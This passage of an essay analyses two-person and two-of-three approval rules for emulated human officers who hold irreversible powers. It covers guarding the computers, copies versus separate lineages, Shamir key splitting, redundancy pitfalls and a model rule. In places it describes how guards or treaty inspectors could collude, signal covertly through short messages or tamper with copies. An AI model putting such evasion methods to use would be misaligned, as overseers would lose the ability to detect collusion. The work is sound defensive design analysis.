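If each officer has one technician, a plotter can get each approval through either the officer or her technician, so there are four possible pairs of conspirators. Requiring two technicians to act together on each side brings the risk back to about that of two unrelated humans in a locked room.

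This separation conflicts with the earlier idea of running duplicates to detect tampering. If both operators ran both officers and compared the results, they could expose an edit by either operator. But each operator would then have copies of both minds and could rehearse on them.

### Who guards the computers?

The no-lone zone therefore has to cover the computers, the signing devices, the register and every stored snapshot, including backups and the examiners' test copies. Snapshots are harder to guard than warheads because a thief can copy a disc and leave the original on the shelf, so counting the discs won't reveal the theft as counting warheads would.

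The guards could also betray the ministry. If they are emulations, they run on computers that need guards of their own. Human guards avoid that problem because nobody can save them, restart them or run them a thousand times faster. Two humans at a door with two locks can still fall asleep or take bribes together, but nuclear forces already accept that risk. The chain of guards could reasonably end with them, as long as the locks protect every means of reaching the officers.

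Simple equipment would make the guards' work easier. The Department of the Air Force suggests a small device whose only job is to check for a regular "keep alive" message from the main processor and shut off the weapon's critical functions if the message stops. Inspectors could examine a similarly simple signing device much more thoroughly than an emulator.

They would still have to trust the tools used to build it. The Department suggests buying such tools "blind", so suppliers don't know the software is for a nuclear weapon and can't target it. A ministry could buy parts for a signing device that way, but it might struggle to hide the purpose of a computer big enough to run a human mind.

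Shulman would put his treaty monitors inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Both countries could read the code, but they would also need to check that the computer was running it. Each could send its own inspectors, so neither would have to trust a guard chosen by the other.

A single government has no such rival. The Department of the Air Force lets software developers and the team that checks them share a superior only at the level of a major command's commander or an agency's director, but that superior can still give orders to both. If one minister can appoint and dismiss both host operators, she can replace them until she finds two who will give her control of A1 and B1, even if the computer rooms are locked.

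## Versions of the rule that could still work

A ministry that has secured its computers must still decide whom to appoint. It could pair two copies, two forks who have lived apart for years, emulations from two lineages, or an emulation and a biological human. It could also appoint three officers from three lineages and let any two approve an order. The ratings below are inferences. They assume each emulation has her own host operator and every officer has a signing key stored outside her mind.

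| Design | Deny a lone opportunity | Catch errors | Deter betrayal | Survive the capture of one officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | Good | Poor, except for slips | Poor | Poor |
| Two long-separated forks | Good | Fair, if tests confirm it | Fair | Poor to fair |
| Two lineages | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| An emulation and a biological human | Good | Good, at human speed | Good | Very good |
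| Any two of three lineages | Good | Good, if one officer's objection counts | Good | Good, and the office keeps working |

All five designs can stop an officer from acting alone, because that job depends mainly on keys and locks. Two copies do the other three jobs badly because they share beliefs, temptations and loved ones. A copy is more useful as a spare. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that values stored in many places can survive any local accident. If a fire destroys A1's computer, A2 can take over with the same training. But having a spare doesn't protect the ministry from misconduct by A1.

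Forks that separated long ago may have developed different judgement, but only testing them can show whether they have. They protect least against coercion, because someone who kidnaps A's daughter may be able to control both forks.

With two lineages, the kidnapper needs two hostages. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017) describes how criminals have managed this with humans. In December 2004 a gang seized relatives of two Northern Bank officials in Northern Ireland, who each had keys to the vault, and sent both men to work the next day. After their colleagues went home, they let the robbers in, and the gang took £26.5 million. In the 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow, an employee had told the gang which two guards held the keys and combinations. A ministry with two lineages should therefore keep the duty list secret.

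A biological human is the hardest partner to subvert by computer, because no operator can pause her, restore her to an earlier state or test a bribe on a copy of her. She must come from outside the emulation's lineage. This rules out the original human, A, even if she is still alive, because she and her emulation, A1, share a past just as two forks do. The human partner also needs time to check each step, so the emulation has to slow down or wait for her.

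With three lineages, two officers can still act when the third is ill, offline or under threat. But an attacker still needs only two approvals and can choose the two officers who are easiest to reach.

### Inspectors from rival lineages

The nearest precedent is the treaty inspection plan that Shulman sketches in a single paragraph. Two rival states, each run by copies from its own lineage, agree to restrict some dangerous technology and send copies to joint inspection teams, which work like this:

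1. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering.
2. All members can inspect the same sensor feeds, so one side can't hide a recording from the other.
3. The team observes and tests everyone the treaty covers.
4. It sends only short, public messages. Short messages leave little room for a hidden code, and both governments can read them.
5. Each member has her own way to alert the outside world to a violation.
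6. The team regularly returns to a saved state and so forgets any military secrets it has seen.

The plan protects each state against violations that the other wants to hide. An inspector from the cheating state's lineage might keep quiet, but her colleague, who serves the other state, sees the same feeds and can raise the alarm alone. The cheating government would have to corrupt that colleague too to silence the team. Although the inspectors are reset, Shulman would let governments use their information to punish a violation.

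All this assumes that the computers really run the published program, that the sensors show what is happening, and that a violation leaves something they can detect. It also assumes that short messages can't carry secrets, which may be too optimistic. If an inspector and her government had agreed beforehand that a routine report sent before noon meant "attack", even a one-word report could convey that.

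The most important assumption is that the two lineages remain rivals. Shulman suggests extending the scheme until many lineages form a single world authority. Inspectors serving that authority might have less reason to expose one another, and two lineages that had agreed to cheat a third would both stay silent.

Inspection also differs from joint approval because one inspector can raise the alarm even if her colleague is asleep. Opening the spillway takes two officers, and a rival may refuse for reasons unrelated to the flood.

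### Wrongful action and deadlock

Suppose each officer would betray the ministry with probability p = 0.001. Suppose also that, when a valid order arrives, she is unavailable or refuses it with probability u = 0.02. These figures are invented, and for now the officers' failures are independent. If both of two officers must approve, the probabilities of wrongful action and of deadlock are

p² and 1 − (1 − u)²

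If any two of three may approve, they are

3p²(1 − p) + p³ and 3u²(1 − u) + u³

| Who must approve | Wrongful action, per million | Valid orders that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Both of two | 1 | 4.0% |
| All of three | 0.001 | 5.9% |
| Any two of three lineages | 3 | 0.12% |
| Any two of three, where two are copies | 950 | 1.9% |

Adding a third lineage triples the risk of wrongful action, because three pairs could then conspire instead of one, but it cuts the risk of deadlock by a factor of more than 30. If opportunities for betrayal and valid orders arise equally often, adding it is worthwhile unless a wrongful act is more than about 19,000 times as bad as a failed valid order. A government might believe that about a nuclear launch, but probably not about the dam, where inaction could flood a city.

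In the last row, A1 and A2 have a correlation of ρ = 0.95, the figure used earlier for betrayal, and here it also covers refusals and absences. The two copies nearly always agree, and when they do, they can outvote B1. Wrongful action rises to about one in 1,000, and the three-officer panel performs almost exactly like A1 alone.

A ministry with only two lineages could still use the extra copy if it required the two approvals to come from different lineages. B1 would then have to approve every order, and either A1 or A2 could give the second approval. The chance of wrongful action would fall back to about one in a million. Valid orders would fail about 2.0 percent of the time if the copies' absences were independent, as when their computers break down separately, or 3.9 percent if the copies were nearly always absent together.

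Treating a refusal as an absence creates another problem. If B1 refuses because the police report is missing, two colleagues who didn't notice can approve the order without her. Suppose each officer independently misses a defect 1 percent of the time. Requiring approval from both of two officers would let through 100 of every million defective orders, while requiring it from any two of three would let through 298.

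The ministry could instead let the third officer replace someone who is absent but not someone who objects, so nobody could outvote an officer who found an error. If half of the 2 percent consists of absences and half of mistaken refusals, about 2.0 percent of valid orders would fail or need outside review, which is about half the deadlock rate of a pair.

### Splitting a key three ways

Software could count signatures, but someone might alter the count. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to split a key so that no one can use it until enough people contribute their pieces. It starts with an old puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

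Shamir's solution uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point. To let any two of three officers recover a key K, a machine chooses a random number a and calculates

q(x) = K + ax (mod m)

for x = 1, 2 and 3. The notation "mod m" means keeping only the remainder after division by m, a prime number larger than K. Each officer receives one result, called a share.

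For example, let m be 97, K be 42 and a be 30. The shares are 72, 5 and 35. The first two officers subtract 72 from 5 to get −67, which leaves a remainder of 30 when divided by 97. This is a, and they subtract it from 72 to get the key, 42. If an officer knows only her own share, 72, each of the 97 possible keys fits it with exactly one value of a, so she learns nothing about the key from her share. Real systems use far larger numbers. To require k people instead of two, the machine replaces the line with a curve that k points determine.

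Duplicating a share doesn't help anyone recover the key. If technicians start another copy of A with access to A's share, the two copies have the same point, which isn't enough to determine the line. They could recover the key only if someone issued the new copy a different point. Issuing one share per lineage would therefore have an effect similar to the shared vote that Shulman and Bostrom suggest for people who duplicate themselves.

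Shamir also explains how to replace the shares without changing the key. The machine chooses a new value of a, so a thief can't combine an old share with a new one. Shamir notes that a departing executive's share is gone only when even the executive can't recover it. An emulated officer might leave behind a backup that can still access her share, so the ministry should issue new shares and destroy the old ones whenever an officer leaves or technicians restore one from a backup.

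Combining the shares is still the weak point, as it is when a key is split in two. In Shamir's example, a company's cheque-signing device reads the executives' cards, builds a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and then destroys the copy. Cryptographers have since devised threshold signatures, which would suit the spillway better because they let people sign together without assembling the whole key.

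### Can a third officer reduce security?

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned after the September 11 attacks that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. He describes three ways extra protection can backfire: a single cause can disable every part, people can leave the work to others, and feeling safe can encourage people to take risks. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his argument.

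Sagan illustrates a shared cause with aircraft engines. An extra engine helps if the others stop, but it might also catch fire and destroy them. He assumes that 40 percent of engine failures disable all the engines. If, for illustration, each engine fails on 1 percent of flights, a plane loses all power on 1 percent of flights with one engine, 0.8 percent with two, and 1.2 percent with three.

A disloyal officer can defeat the rule alone only if she can take over a colleague's approval, perhaps through a maintenance link that the ministry forgot. Such a link affects the risk far more than the choice between two officers and three. If one disloyal officer in a hundred can use one, the risk of wrongful action rises from 1 to about 21 in a million when both of two lineages must approve, and from 3 to about 33 in a million when any two of three are enough.

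Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that an earlier article overemphasized such pitfalls. He separates failures that one part induces in another from failures with a common external cause. The distinction is useful here because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. In all five designs, separate computers and keys make it harder for one officer to corrupt another. They don't help with the stuck sensor. The remedy for that is a partner who learned about the gauges from someone else.

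People may also check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Norman gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and he suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the reason nobody noticed the mistake.

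The size of this effect is uncertain. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's model, in which a single guard is 75 percent effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards achieve nothing. Bunn replies that this result depends on the assumed numbers. He proposes instead multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added, which keeps it above zero.

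Suppose officers behaved like these guards, and a defective order passed only if all of them missed the defect. On Sagan's numbers, one officer would miss 25 percent of defects, two would miss 16 percent and three would miss 17 percent. On Bunn's, two would miss 13 percent and three 10 percent. A second officer helps in both models, so the objection doesn't rule out any of the four pairs, though a human may be tempted to rely on a partner who can do hours of study in a few seconds. The third officer helps only on Bunn's numbers, which is another reason to call her only when someone is absent.

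Bunn adds that more staff can make a two-person rule possible where there were too few people before, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule.

Sagan illustrates overconfidence with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in the booster rocket, the second as a backup. The night before the launch, the manufacturer's managers stopped supporting a delay after an official reminded them of the second ring. The cold made both rings less resilient, and both failed. Two copies of A could lead people to make the same mistake, because their matching approvals look like independent evidence.

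Using three lineages could also create overconfidence, because a risk of three in a million sounds negligible. Sagan cautions in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* that events with a low daily probability become likely over time. If a government appointed new teams of officers to a thousand such posts every year for 50 years, it would appoint 50,000 teams. The chance that at least one team contained two willing traitors would be about 14 percent with three lineages and 5 percent with two.

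Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* supports part of Sagan's argument with a simulation of a guard force. When managers hired more guards without adding capacity to supervise them, security rose at first and then fell, because infiltrators could join more easily. Shirking made the decline worse. Overconfidence didn't cause a decline by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltration. Similarly, a ministry with three lineages would need to vet three people as thoroughly as it had vetted two.

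Norman describes a danger that Sagan doesn't list. Dedicated workers defeat safety measures that stop them from doing their jobs, for instance by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. If two officers must both approve, one valid order in 25 fails, so conscientious officers might start leaving signed approvals for each other "just in case". Each could then act alone. Officers would face this temptation much less often if approval from any two of three lineages were enough.

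Bunn suggests addressing the dispute with evidence from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage with non-lethal weapons. The results could show how the number of guards affects their performance. The staged orders that test a pair of forks could provide similar evidence for all five designs. Bunn also advises having people outside the guard force design these exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk.

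### Different people from the same school

Choosing officers from different lineages doesn't guarantee independence. A and B may have attended the same academy, read the same newspapers and worked for the same minister. A biological human may share that background too. The one-in-a-million figure assumes no correlation between two officers' willingness to betray. If the correlation were only 0.01, the figure would be about eleven in a million.

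A single event can also give unrelated people the same motive. In October 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her. Both were Sikhs, and the Indian army had stormed the Golden Temple, Sikhism's holiest shrine, that June. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* advises leaders never to assume that their staff are too loyal to be turned by ideology, shifting allegiances or personal incentives. It cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

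The ministry can reduce these common influences by using different instructors and employers for each officer. It could also choose officers whose backers oppose one another, as in Shulman's treaty teams, such as nominees of rival political parties. Rivals would probably refuse more valid orders. If each officer's rate of absence and refusal rose from 2 to 10 percent, requiring approval from both members of a pair would block 19 percent of valid orders, while requiring approval from any two of three officers would block only 2.8 percent. A ministry that wants rivals to check each other therefore has a strong reason to appoint three.

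### A model rule

The following rule is based on the arguments and evidence above. It would apply to a short list of irreversible acts, each with a written standard. No government or author has proposed it, and nobody has tested it.

1. Three officers hold the post, and any two may approve an order. They come from three different human beings and learn the work from different teachers. Copies and forks of one person count as one officer. This clause prevents one person's blind spot or disloyalty from supplying both approvals.
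2. Each emulated officer has a different host operator, and no minister can appoint, dismiss or restart more than one officer or operator. An attacker who captures one of them then still needs another.
3. Each lineage has one share of the signing key, which the officer never sees. The ministry reissues the shares whenever technicians restore or replace an officer or find that a snapshot is missing. This stops a duplicate or a stolen snapshot from acting as the second officer.
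4. The approving officers run at the same speed, read an order whose text nobody can change, and answer it once. Without this clause, a fast officer could act before her colleague reacted, or an operator could repeat the question until someone agreed.
5. Any officer can raise an alarm outside the ministry alone. If she identifies a breach of the written standard, the order waits until biological human reviewers decide. For each act, the law states in advance what happens if they run out of time. Two officers then can't overrule a colleague who has found a real error, and one officer can't block a valid order indefinitely.
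6. Outside examiners send staged defective orders and bribes without warning. They tell the legislature how often the officers fail together, but keep secret which approaches worked. The tests guard against shirking and against the belief that three signatures must be safe.
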